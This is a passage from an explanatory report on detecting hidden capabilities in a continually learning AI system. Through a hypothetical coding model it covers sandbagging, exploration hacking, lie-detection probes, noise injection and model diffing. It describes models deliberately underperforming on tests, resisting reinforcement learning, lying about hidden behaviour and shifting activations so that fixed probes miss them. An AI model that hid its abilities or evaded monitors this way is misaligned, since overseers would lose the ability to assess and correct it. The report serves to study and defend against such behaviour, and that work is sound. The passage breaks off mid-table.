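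This is a fair objection to the claim that every update makes an evaluation worthless. But relying on it requires a way to tell how much the system's capability has changed, and the size of an update is a poor guide to that. The Rio Times reports that GPT-6 Astra raised a smaller model's maths score by about 40 points by changing only 0.016% of its weights. If an equally small update raised CodeBot's exploit score by as much, the March baseline would be useless.

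Small changes can also add up. If CodeBot's true capability rose by an average of 0.1 points a day, no daily test would detect it, but after 180 days the March baseline would be 18 points too low. Evaluators therefore have to compare each version with the release version, because comparing it with the previous day's would always show almost no change.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests "drift bounds", which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested and trigger a new evaluation if it moved too far. It acknowledges that nobody has fully developed such bounds. To protect a capability baseline, a bound would have to support a claim of the form

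C₁ ≤ C₀ + L · d,

where C₀ is the capability at release, C₁ the capability now, d the distance the system has moved, and L the largest gain in capability that one unit of distance could bring. If L were 5 points and the developer could tolerate a 10-point error, the old baseline would hold until d reached 2.

Estimating L would take many trial runs in which systems learned from different kinds of work and evaluators had good reason to think the systems weren't holding back. Even then, real use might produce a sharper jump than any of the trials did, like the abrupt change in Shao and colleagues' customer service agent. A single note describing a working exploit could cause a similar jump in CodeBot's success rate.

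Choosing how to measure the distance is just as difficult. A developer can measure changes in the weights or the notes without the system's cooperation, but those measurements don't translate directly into capability. Differences in exploit scores are more relevant, but a system that hides its new skill will appear to have hardly changed. Harmless tasks such as finding and explaining bugs are a useful compromise because they need many of the same skills. If CodeBot's debugging score has risen by 20 points since March while its exploit score has risen by 2, the developer shouldn't rely on the old baseline until it can explain the difference.

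## Training a copy of the model to reveal what it can do

CodeBot's score of 32% in September could mean that it learned little or that it hides most of what it learned, and removing its refusals doesn't show which is true. Evaluators can instead train it on the task itself, in this case breaking into programs. This task-specific fine-tuning penalises failure at that one skill, whatever the reason.

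### The procedure

Redwood Research describes the method as training on one set of tasks and testing on another. For CodeBot, it would work like this:

1. Save a snapshot of CodeBot, make a copy and switch off the copy's ordinary learning. The copy keeps its notes, since its skills may depend on them, but from now on only the evaluators' training can change it.
2. Divide the 200 practice programs at random into 100 for training and 100 for testing.
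3. Have security experts break into the training programs and record each step.
4. Train the copy to reproduce these demonstrations. The evaluators can also let it attempt the programs itself and reward the attempts that succeed.
5. Test the copy on the 100 programs it hasn't seen, then delete it or lock it away, since it may now be better at writing exploits. The CodeBot that customers use never receives this training.

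For this to work, a copy that would hold back on the test programs must also hold back on the training programs, where training can correct it. This is likely if there are many similar programs and they are split at random. It is less likely in Redwood's example, where ten very different dangerous tasks are split five and five. If a model holds back only when asked to collude with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, training may never correct the behaviour.

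### What good demonstrations guarantee

Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* sets out what this training can promise. Afterwards, the model should do at least as well as the lower of two levels: the level of the demonstrations, and the best the model can do by imitating them. In symbols,

S ≥ min(D, I),

where S is the score after training, D the level of the demonstrations and I the level the model can reach by imitation. Suppose the experts can break into 80% of programs like these, and CodeBot can follow their methods well enough to break into 60%. After training it should score at least 60%, however much it withheld before. If the experts manage only 40%, the guarantee stops at 40%.

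Redwood illustrates this with chess. If a model trained on grandmasters' moves still plays worse than a grandmaster, it probably never had a grandmaster's ability. If it plays as well as one, it may still be hiding much greater ability.

The guarantee holds because a model can't reproduce successful steps and fail on purpose at the same time. Training may remove the tendency to hold back altogether, or only on tasks that resemble the demonstrations. Either is enough if the test tasks also resemble the demonstrations.

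But imitating people may not be the best way for a model to do a task. Redwood Research's essay on elicitation mentions that AI agents in RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. A model that copies human methods could do worse than it would with its own, so a low score after this training doesn't prove that the model can't do the task.

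The helpful-only CodeBot from March is an easy source of demonstrations, but it breaks into only 30% of the programs. Even if the developer discards its failures, the remaining demonstrations cover only programs that the old version could already handle. Training on them might stop the September copy from holding back, but its score might still not show anything it has learned since March.

### Reinforcement learning and exploration hacking

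Evaluators can often check that an exploit works even if they couldn't have written it. In those cases, they can train the copy by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. This requires no demonstrations, but it only works if some attempts succeed.

A formula from Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, shows how much depends on the starting point. If p₀(y) is the chance that the model gives answer y before training, the ideal result of a common kind of reinforcement learning is

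q(y) = p₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where q(y) is the chance afterwards, R(y) the reward, β the strength of the pull towards the starting model, and Z a constant that makes the chances add up to 1. Suppose a working exploit earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a working exploit by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If CodeBot produces one in every 1,000 attempts, the formula takes its success rate to about 96%. If it produces one in every billion, the rate stays near 0.002%, and a real training run would almost certainly never see a success to reinforce.

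A model could hide a capability from this kind of training by exploration hacking, or avoiding successful actions during reinforcement learning so that they are never reinforced. Redwood Research imagines a model that noticed an unknown flaw in Linux while training on its source code. If the model reliably avoids using the flaw, no attempt earns a reward, so training doesn't change its behavior. Evaluators would see the same result if the task were too hard for the model.

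Exploration hacking is harder when the model doesn't know which actions will earn a reward, or when good and bad attempts are so similar that the model sometimes succeeds by accident. Evaluators can also tell the model which approach to try and check whether it does. This won't help if they don't know the approach exists, as with the Linux flaw.

### Experiments with models that hide known abilities

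Researchers test these methods on models they built to underperform, so that they know how much ability there is to recover. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tried to bring out the hidden abilities of small password-locked models without using the password.

On tasks with long answers, such as programming, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on a weaker model's answers raised scores above the weaker model's own but often left much of the ability hidden. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming ability but did worse on maths, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution.

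*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversarial version of the test. At the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations, one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team had to identify those two. Before the second team could train the models, it classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and suspected all three honest ones.

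Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored both models' full performance on that task. Other kinds of training were less reliable. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and training it on a demonstration of a science question also raised its score on hacking exercises by 17 points. Oak underperformed only on the hacking exercises, and training it on other tasks had almost no effect on that score. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests revealed no hidden ability and lowered most scores. Taylor and colleagues note that this method had worked in earlier studies, often with training data much closer to the test. Their result is another reason not to rely on a helpful-only version of CodeBot to reveal a skill that CodeBot withholds selectively.

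Even with training, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly. It missed Oak because it had no time to set up training on the hacking exercises, and some honest models improved enough to look suspicious. Bringing out a hidden ability was therefore easier than proving that a model had hidden it, and may be enough for someone who only needs to know how dangerous a frozen model is.

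### Weak supervisors and resistance to reinforcement learning

The evaluators in those experiments could train on a better model's answers. Ryd and colleagues examined what happens when the supervisor is weaker than the model it trains. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, they used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the underperforming model, GPT-4o-mini as the weak supervisor and Llama 3.1-8B as the very weak one. The tasks were olympiad maths, science questions and competitive programming. The team that built the underperforming models knew how the other team would train them and could prepare.

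| Training | Share of full performance recovered |
| --- | --- |
| Supervised, on the weak supervisor's answers | 85–94% |
| Supervised, on the very weak supervisor's answers | 40% on maths |
| Supervised, on ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Almost no gain on maths |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 88–99%, even with the very weak supervisor |
| The same with the very weak supervisor, when the model could tell training from use | 36% on maths, 60% on science |

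Reinforcement learning failed in two ways. When the weak supervisor gave the rewards, the model learned to write convincing wrong answers. When the rewards came from ten verified answers, the model's answers never varied enough to include a correct one. When supervised training came first, the model began to try correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then make more likely.

The last row of the table shows a possible weakness in the method, since a model could cooperate during training and go back to underperforming afterwards. This weakness matters most to a developer who wants good work from the model after training. It matters less to an evaluator of dangerous capabilities, because a copy that breaks into programs during reinforcement learning has already shown that it can. The evaluator should therefore record the copy's successes on new programs during training as well as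 its final test score. Supervised training doesn't provide this evidence, because the training text already contains the correct steps.

*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) studied models that resisted reinforcement learning and tested several countermeasures. Supervised training on good examples recovered the ability most effectively. On biology questions, one model's score rose from 80% to 98% after ten training steps. On programming tasks, the examples were the best solutions from a smaller model, and even the more resistant of two models recovered fully after about 100 steps.

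They also found that detailed rewards make training harder to resist. If a programming task has many tests and each one earns some credit, attempts that pass different tests can get different rewards, which gives training something to reinforce. CodeBot's evaluators could likewise give separate credit for finding a flaw, making the program crash, and taking control of it.

These results favour using demonstrations first and reinforcement learning second. But Jang and colleagues used 14-billion-weight models from one family, and they note that complete good examples may not exist for the tasks that matter most. They suggest using examples from weaker models or easier tasks instead. Ryd and colleagues' results make this more promising, at least for short problems with clear answers.

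### Was the ability revealed or taught?

None of these experiments involved a system that had kept learning after release. Evaluators of such a system want to know what it learned from experience, but the training they use to find out can itself teach the skill they are trying to measure.

This happened to some extent in Taylor and colleagues' experiment. Honest models also improved after a single demonstration, by 10 points in two cases. Oak improved by about 35 points on the hacking exercises, but the password improved its score by only 13, so the other 22 points can't be ability that the password would have unlocked. Most models reached nearly 100% at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way, which let the models win by repeating the demonstrated moves. The second team also kept whichever stage of training scored best on the test, which can make chance variation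 look like a gain.

Li and Liu propose that training elicits an ability if the model could already produce the behaviour within a realistic number of attempts, and creates one if it could not. An evaluator could let CodeBot try each program 1,000 times before training. A few successes would show that it could already do the task. But if CodeBot withheld the skill on every attempt, as the evaluator fears it might, the results would look the same as if it lacked the skill.

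Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, look instead at how much information a model takes from its training examples. Let ℓᵢ be the number of bits needed to encode the answer to example i using the model's predictions just before it trains on that example. Better predictions need fewer bits. If L is the average number of bits for new examples after training, the excess description length over n examples is

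EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L), with the sum running from i = 1 to n.

Suppose two versions of CodeBot each train on four demonstrations, and both end with L = 1. The first needs 9, 3, 1 and 1 bits for them in turn, so its EDL is 8 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 10. The second needs 9, 8, 6 and 5, so its EDL is 8 + 7 + 5 + 4 = 24. Both start and finish at the same level, but the second took more than twice as much information from the demonstrations. This suggests that the first already had more of the skill.

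The measure isn't a test for sandbagging. Donoway and colleagues develop it with proofs and toy models, and show that learning the required answer format can also cause rapid early improvement. Evaluators would still need to know what value is normal for the task.

### A control trained from the release version

A more direct check is to give the helpful-only version from March the same training. It has none of CodeBot's experience since release, so its improvement shows roughly how much the training teaches. The following invented numbers are scores on the 100 test programs.

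| Version | Before training | After training | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful-only, March | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Copy of CodeBot, September | 32% | 70% | 38 points |

If the demonstrations taught both versions equally, they account for 15 of the September copy's 38 points. The other 23 points are ability it had but didn't show:

(70 − 32) − (45 − 30) = 23.

Its true capability before the training was then 32 + 23 = 55%, or 25 points more than at release. The scores after training give the same learning gain, 70 − 45 = 25 points. With only 100 test programs, chance alone could typically move the 23-point estimate by about nine points, so the evaluators should use more programs if they can.

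The assumption that the demonstrations taught both versions equally may be wrong in either direction. If the September copy already knew everything in them, the training taught it nothing, and its true capability was already 70% before the training. Or six months of debugging might have made it a faster learner, so it learned more from the demonstrations than the March version did. In the extreme case, it withheld nothing and all 38 points came from the training.

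To narrow this down, the evaluators could train both versions on an unfamiliar but harmless skill, such as a new programming language, and compare how quickly they improve. If the September copy learns no faster than the March version, the extreme case becomes less likely. Until the evaluators can rule out the higher figure, they should plan for a capability of 70%.

If the 100 demonstrations did teach CodeBot's copy the skill, the CodeBot that customers use might learn it from 100 similar sessions with security researchers. A frozen product could not learn it this way. When a system keeps learning, its score after training is therefore both an estimate of what the system may be hiding and an early indication of what it could soon learn.

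### Skills that nobody else can demonstrate

After months of work, CodeBot may know things about particular software that no expert knows. Suppose it has discovered from thousands of debugging sessions that a certain payment program fails when two requests arrive in an unusual order. An expert who doesn't know this can't demonstrate an exploit that depends on it, so the guarantee covers skill only up to the level of the exploits the expert can write.

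People can partly make up for this with time. Redwood Research's essay on elicitation notes that a person can spend a week constructing an action that an AI agent produces in five minutes. Extra time works for skills that are hard only because they need careful work, but it's less useful when CodeBot's advantage comes from knowledge the expert lacks and wouldn't know to look for.

CodeBot's own records could provide better demonstrations. If it found and exploited flaws during authorised security work, evaluators could train the copy on those sessions, which show methods that suit CodeBot. CodeBot also wrote them itself, which matters because models may recognise text that they didn't write. A scheming model could therefore imitate an expert's demonstrations during training and still hold back when it generates its own answers. Redwood mentions a similar idea from the researcher Fabien Roger,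 who suggests mixing passages by humans irregularly into a model's own text so that the model can't predict which kind comes next. However, CodeBot's records are incomplete because they contain only what it chose to show its customers.

Demonstrations may also stop working if models reason in ways that people can't write out. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* warns that future models may use English in idiosyncratic ways or reason in numbers instead of words. An expert could still write the finished exploit, but not the reasoning that would lead that model to it.

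### The ability to learn over months

A short training run mainly tests skills that a system can use in a short task. A continually learning system may have the more important ability to become good at something over months of work. CodeBot might fail to break into an unfamiliar program in a day but succeed after a month of studying it.

Redwood Research considers a model that learns by updating an internal state as it works. Training on tasks that last only days might give it the ability to learn over a month. Training methods for such models are known to have trouble with very long sequences, so developers might be unable to train the model to display a month's learning, even though it could do so by itself. The model could then easily hide this ability.

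The same problem affects ordinary CodeBot if it learns mostly through its notes. A demonstration of a month's learning would have to show which notes to write on the first day and how they helped on the thirtieth. Evaluators could produce many such demonstrations in parallel, but each would take at least a month unless they found a way to speed up the work. With reinforcement learning, each final reward would take just as long to arrive. Evaluators could reward intermediate steps, such as writing an accurate note, but only if they knew which steps lead to success.

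A system could also hold back by deliberately not learning, which Redwood Research distinguishes from hiding an ability it already has. If CodeBot did this, it wouldn't yet have the ability and so couldn't use it to cause harm. But a copy trained for a week would show little of what CodeBot could learn, and CodeBot could start learning at full speed if the circumstances that discouraged it changed.

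### Test models that researchers built to underperform

Every model that underperformed in these experiments did so because researchers had trained or instructed it to. The same is true of *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026), which uses password-locked models, including one with extra training meant to make its hidden ability harder to recover.

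A hidden ability might be harder to bring out if the hiding arose naturally. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a model with its own goals might adapt to resist the training, whereas the models they studied followed a fixed habit. Greenblatt and colleagues found some evidence that how the habit began matters. In a toy task, models that had hidden an ability from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to reveal it as models that had learned to hide it later, though both needed few examples.

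A model that has to work out when and how to underperform could also be easier to detect, because it may write down its reasoning. Jang and colleagues' monitors caught their models partly by reading that reasoning. Taylor and colleagues' models didn't need to reason about underperforming because the behaviour was already built in.

Redwood argues that the cause of underperformance may not matter very much. If a model's holding back depends on reasoning that makes it worse at the training task, training should remove that reasoning wherever it came from. Success with several different kinds of underperforming model would support this view. Existing experiments provide some support, since good demonstrations recovered most or all of the hidden ability in programming, science and biology.

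If a system learned over months of work to hold back on tests, its reasons might be stored partly in its notes and partly in its weights, and the same experience might also have taught it to recognize evaluations. Researchers could begin to study this by letting a small model learn harmless skills in an environment where high test scores lead to restrictions, without instructing it to underperform. If it started to hold back, they could compare its test scores with its performance at work, then train a copy and measure how much of the difference the copy recovers.

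## Reading the model's internals, memory and update records

When evaluators have neither good demonstrations nor a way to check CodeBot's attempts, they can still look for evidence of its capabilities in its internal activity, weights, notes and learning records. This evidence doesn't depend on CodeBot trying to perform well.

| Method | What the evaluator examines | What a positive result shows |
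| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | Internal activity during a task | The system may intend to withhold something |
| Noise injection | Scores after small random changes to the weights | The system has an ability it wasn't showing |
| Comparison of snapshots | The same system at two dates | Something changed, and sometimes on what subject |
| Inspection of memory | Stored notes | Certain knowledge is available to the system |
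| Inspection of update records | What the system trained on, and when | The system had an opportunity to learn something |

### Probes

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that an evaluator trains on these numbers. The most common kind computes

score = w · h + b,

where h is the list of activations, w a list of weights of the same length and b a constant. To choose w and b, the evaluator records activations while the model makes honest and dishonest statements, and finds the values that best separate the two groups. On a new task, the probe raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

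In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, the team looking for underperforming models built probes like this. The probes gave clearly raised scores for Cedar, the model that underperformed on many tasks. But the team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them, and named Cedar as the only model fit for release. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar's probe scores were higher when it was underperforming than when it had the password.

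The probes failed on Oak, which underperformed only at hacking, and they made two honest models look suspicious. The opposing team had given one of these a habit of using double negatives, expecting it to set off probes. The other looked suspicious when the researchers compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not when they used a larger set. The researchers later tried probes trained specifically on underperformance, but these were no better overall.

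In *Did you lie?*, a later paper from the same institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested lie detectors on models prompted to lie and on 13 models they had trained to conceal something. One type of trained model deliberately did badly on maths questions in English and denied it when asked. The table shows median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly identified. Guessing would score 0.50.

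| Detector | Prompted to lie | Trained to lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the model's statement | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on its answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on its answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Cooney and colleagues also found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold for an influential earlier probe. The probe's developers had reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. With the threshold corrected, it caught 73.2%.

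Part of the drop on trained models may also come from where the threshold was set. The probe on the model's statement had an AUROC of 0.75 on them, meaning that a randomly chosen lie scored higher than a randomly chosen honest answer 75% of the time. Its scores therefore still helped separate lies from honest answers, even though its yes-or-no classifications were close to chance. The "did you lie?" probe worked well when a prompt, rather than training, produced one of the same hidden behaviours, so the training itself seems to have caused that probe's drop.

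This matters for continual learning because a system that learns through its weights acquires its habits by training. If CodeBot instead holds back because of a note it reads before each test, it is more like the prompted models, and a probe might work better.

A flag from a lie-detection probe can be stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose a probe flags 31% of lies and 1% of honest answers, for a balanced accuracy of 0.65. If an evaluator initially thinks an answer has a 5% chance of being a lie, a flag raises that chance to about 62%, while no flag lowers it only to about 3.5%. A flag is much weaker evidence if the probe often flags honest answers, as in the auditing game.

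A probe for lying also works only if the model represents what it is doing as a lie. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of earlier test models and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Some may just have learned to give certain answers. If CodeBot's updates gradually made it worse at exploits in formal tests without creating any internal representation of holding back, a lie detector might have nothing to detect.

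### Noise injection

Noise injection means making small random changes to a model's weights and testing it again. This usually worsens the results of a model that is already performing as well as it can, but a model that is holding back may improve if the noise disrupts whatever makes it hold back before damaging the skill being tested.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried about 100 noise levels with five random patterns each. They measured the improvement ratio,

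φ = m / b,

where b is the score without noise and m the best score with noise. Across their models and tests, the average ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models doing their best and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models that underperformed. A classifier that saw only this ratio correctly identified 96.2% of cases from models it had not trained on.

In their most realistic case, they told Mistral Large to do its best on maths problems. While looking for the problems, it found a developer's note that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It then solved 66.6% of 30 problems. Two noisy versions of the model solved all 30, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note.

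Taylor and colleagues got much weaker results with Cedar and Oak. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.038 where they did not, and the two sets of ratios overlapped a lot. In models that were prompted to underperform, the ratio was typically about 2. The use of training instead of a prompt can't fully explain the weaker results, because two password-locked models in Tice and colleagues' experiments improved at least threefold. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tried a related method, adding noise to the activations of one layer, on three models trained to keep a secret. The noise did not significantly help auditors find the secret.

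Picking the best of many noisy versions also inflates the result. If evaluators ran CodeBot's 200-program test 500 times, the luckiest run could beat the average by as much as ten points even if the noise had no effect. They can correct for this by choosing the best noisy version on half the programs and reporting its score on the other half. If that version breaks into 55% of the programs in the second half, CodeBot's weights contain much more skill than its score of 32% suggested. If no noisy version improves, the evaluators have learned little, since noise may damage the model's ability to do a long and delicate task before it stops the model from withholding that ability.

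Evaluators can make a more precise change if they know what the model's activations look like when it tries. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, recorded the activations of small models on the same questions in an honest and an underperforming condition. They took the direction v from the average underperforming state to the average honest one and edited the activations h in a single layer:

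h′ = h + (t − h · v)v,

where t is the average honest value along v. The edit changes the model's position along that one direction and leaves everything else as it was.

This restored most of the missing performance in 28 of 33 cases, with a median recovery of 96%. Of those 33 cases, 15 involved models trained to answer science questions wrongly whenever a message announced an evaluation, and the edit worked in 13 of them. The choice of layer mattered because later layers could restore the signal to underperform if the edit came too early, and the model had already computed its answer if the edit came too late. The method failed on models whose extra training had changed their activations across many layers.

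CodeBot's evaluators don't know when it is being honest. They could present some programs both as a formal test and as an ordinary customer's job, and look for a direction in its activations that separates the two. If CodeBot did better on the disguised jobs, they would already know it had withheld something on those programs, but the direction might help them detect withholding on programs they couldn't disguise. Tan and colleagues found that directions from one set of science questions worked about as well on another, but going from short questions to breaking into software is a much larger step than going between sets of questions.

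### Comparing two snapshots

If the developer saves snapshots of a system that keeps learning, evaluators can compare earlier and later versions. Researchers call comparing two related models "model diffing". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes three methods that require no knowledge of the training data.

A method called Watch the Weights subtracts the old weights of each layer from the new ones and splits the difference into simple patterns:

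W₁ − W₀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

For each term, the update adds uᵢ to the layer's output with strength σᵢ when the layer's input resembles vᵢ. The first few terms therefore show the update's strongest effects. Another method runs both models on ordinary text and averages the difference in their activations over the first few words. An AI agent then uses this average difference to describe what the training was for.

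*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that the two models give to possible next words. It looks for words that training made more likely, even in text unrelated to the training. If September's CodeBot gave the names of attack tools a slightly higher probability than March's did in the middle of a recipe, it would probably have trained on a lot of material about attacks. Evaluators could notice this without CodeBot writing an exploit. The method did significantly better than an earlier one at finding hidden objectives.

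Other methods look for individual features, meaning directions in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) built a shared dictionary of features for a model before and after training. In ten test models with 1 to 9 billion weights, they found features that caused the newly trained behaviour, including false beliefs and emergent misalignment.

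These results don't show which method is best, because the published scores can't be compared. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that one method's developers counted how many individual inputs it flagged correctly, while another method's developers had a language model grade a description of the whole model.

The test models had also mostly learned one narrow thing. Six months of CodeBot's work would leave traces of thousands of projects, and a dangerous skill might be a small part of the difference between the model before and after those months. Comparing monthly snapshots would make each difference smaller and help show when a change happened.

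Some apparent changes may not come from what the system learned. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that differences between models can arise partly from how researchers train the feature dictionary. New customers can also bring new subjects, which activate features the old model already had. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method that addresses this second problem by changing the data and the model separately. For CodeBot, evaluators would first run March's version on September's work, then switch to September's version. Features that appear in the first step come from the new work, and only those that first appear in the second step are likely to come from learning.

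A list of features may also be unable to express some changes. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) proposes building the difference between the two models out of understandable parts, adding them to the old model and measuring how much of the new model's performance they reproduce. A large shortfall means the new model learned something the parts don't capture. But this method compares the performance each model shows, so a skill that CodeBot hides would not appear as a shortfall.

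A simpler approach is to have a language model read both versions' answers and describe how they differ. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that this did about as well as a feature-based method. This is a reasonable way to notice changes in visible behaviour, but it again misses anything the system withholds from its answers.

These comparisons can help evaluators decide what to test, but none of them measures capability. If a comparison revealed that CodeBot had learned about a flaw in payment software, evaluators would still have to test whether it could exploit the flaw.

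### Checking whether safety mechanisms survive

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative piece, Barez proposes "differential interpretability", which means tracking known mechanisms as a model learns. Evaluators would first find the features that make the model refuse harmful requests, perhaps 50 of them. After each batch of updates, they would check that the features still exist and still affect the model's answers.

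Barez argues that checking 50 features could take far fewer resources than testing every kind of prompt, so it could happen after every update. These checks might also give an early warning, because a mechanism could weaken considerably before the model starts failing behavioural tests. He acknowledges that the tools don't exist yet. Current methods describe a fixed model, and continuous checking would have to be automatic and use few resources.

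The proposal works better for checking refusals than for detecting hidden capabilities. Researchers have some idea of how models refuse, but nobody has identified a mechanism for trying one's best that they could check to show that CodeBot isn't holding back. An intact refusal mechanism also wouldn't rule out a new goal elsewhere in the network. If CodeBot learned to classify exploit requests as harmless, the mechanism might stay intact but never activate in response to them.

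### When an old probe stops working

A probe from March reads one direction in CodeBot's activations. Updates can move the information to another direction, so the probe stops detecting it even though CodeBot's honesty hasn't changed.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that probes often got worse after fine-tuning. Retraining them on the updated model recovered most of the loss. The information was usually still in the model but represented differently. The damage depended on the subject of the training. Fine-tuning aimed at privacy did the most harm to probes for private information, which suggests that a probe may be least reliable on the subject a system has been learning about.

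In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes on a small Qwen model lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC, on a scale of 100, after the model learned to refuse more requests. Describing each activation by its similarity to the activations for a fixed set of reference examples substantially reduced this drop, but one version of the technique made the drop worse on a larger model.

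Old probes sometimes still work after a model changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful prompts carried over to models that had gone through distillation, a heavier kind of retraining, even though the models' internal representations had rotated. A change in activations therefore doesn't show that a probe has stopped working, so evaluators have to test the probe itself.

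To do so, they need a fixed set of examples whose correct labels they know. Suppose the March probe had an AUROC of 0.90 on these examples in March and has 0.78 in September. The evaluators train a new probe on September's activations and test it on examples it hasn't seen. If it reaches 0.89, the model still represents the distinction, but differently, and they can switch to the new probe. If it also reaches only 0.78, either the distinction has become harder to read from the activations or the examples no longer elicit it. They should also check how often the old threshold raises an alarm during ordinary work, because a probe can rank examples correctly and still have a useless threshold.

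The probe's main weakness is its labels. Evaluators can tell CodeBot to fail some harmless tasks and use those failures as examples of withholding. These examples can show whether the probe still detects withholding that CodeBot was told to do, but Cooney and colleagues' results show that it may still miss withholding that CodeBot learned.

Rejecting or penalising updates that trigger a fixed probe can favour updates that the probe misses, as with the tests of SalesBot. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that when a model was trained against a fixed probe, its activations shifted so that the probe no longer detected harmful content, although a newly fitted probe still could.

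### Searching notes and training logs

When a system learns by writing notes, evaluators can read what it has stored. For CodeBot, they could search for dangerous knowledge like this:

1. Compare September's notes with March's, and set aside everything that is new or different.
2. Search these entries for the names of known flaws and attack techniques. Then use embeddings to find passages that resemble descriptions of exploits but use other words.
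3. Have security experts read the results together, since one note may describe a flaw and another the order of requests that triggers it.
4. Check the retrieval log to see which tasks used these notes and how they turned out.

If CodeBot's notes contain a working exploit, that knowledge is available to it regardless of its test scores. CodeBot might still fail to retrieve the note at the right moment or adapt the exploit to another program.

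If CodeBot's weights change, the nearest equivalent is a log of its updates. A useful log would record the sessions each update trained on, their rewards, and snapshots of the model from before and after. Barez suggests requiring detailed logs of what models learn during deployment. Evaluators could search such a log for conversations with security researchers, then compare the snapshots from before and after the updates that trained on them.

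The training log records only what CodeBot could have learned. CodeBot may have learned nothing from a session about exploits, or later forgotten what it learned. It may also have pieced together a new attack from hundreds of ordinary debugging sessions, none of which would look dangerous in a search. A notes file can at least be a complete record of what it stores, but evaluators have to interpret a training log together with the weights.

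Records of a system's reasoning can reveal more about its intentions. In one wrong answer, Mistral Large wrote that the correct answer might jeopardise its deployment. Cooney and colleagues had another model read the reasoning of models they had trained to lie, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, better than any probe. But they had kept only cases where the reasoning showed the hidden belief, which favoured this method. Taylor and colleagues searched Cedar's transcripts and found nothing suspicious.

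Another weakness of notes is that CodeBot decides what to write in them. Some of Cooney and colleagues' models reasoned privately that they knew a user's sex, then told the user that they didn't. A system that knows its operators read its notes could likewise leave out its reason for failing a test. It could also leave the reason out without intending to deceive, since a habit stored in its weights can affect its behavior without being written down. Even an honest note may not show how it will affect the system's behavior, as with the harmless-looking lessons in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

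Evaluators can reverse notes as well as remove them. Suppose CodeBot has written that it should avoid risky techniques in formal assessments. Evaluators could give one copy that note, a second copy a note recommending those techniques, and a third copy no note, then run the same exploit test on each. If the second copy does much better, the original note was probably lowering CodeBot's score. If all three score 32%, the note doesn't explain the score, and the cause could be a habit in the weights, another note or a real lack of skill.

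## Re-testing a system while it is in use

When CodeBot passes a release test, the result applies to the weights and notes it had that day, and ordinary use can make that result out of date. In one scenario from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, users push back when CodeBot refuses a request, often because they are security professionals with a good reason for asking. If the updates favour responses that satisfy users, CodeBot learns to give in when people push back. After thousands of such conversations, it refuses less often than it did in the release test, even though nobody set out to attack it.

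*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proved that testing a model's answers before release can't guarantee how the model will behave after its weights change, however many questions the test includes.

### Same answers, different updates

The theorem starts from a set O of forbidden pairs, each consisting of an input and an answer that the model must not give to it. A model passes if it gives none of these answers. It then takes one training step on a dataset V:

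θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V),

where θ stands for the weights, α for the step size and ∇L for the direction in which the error on V grows fastest. The model is robust to V if it still passes after this step, whatever the step size. Bakman and colleagues proved that passing before the step doesn't imply robustness, for any non-empty O and V. They also proved that no black-box evaluation, meaning one that sees only inputs and outputs, can certify robustness. V can be completely harmless, and a forbidden answer could be a working exploit.

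The theorem holds because different weights can produce the same answers and still respond differently to training. For example, consider a toy network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by a second. Two versions of it train on one example, with input 1 and correct output 1.1, using a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss.

| | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
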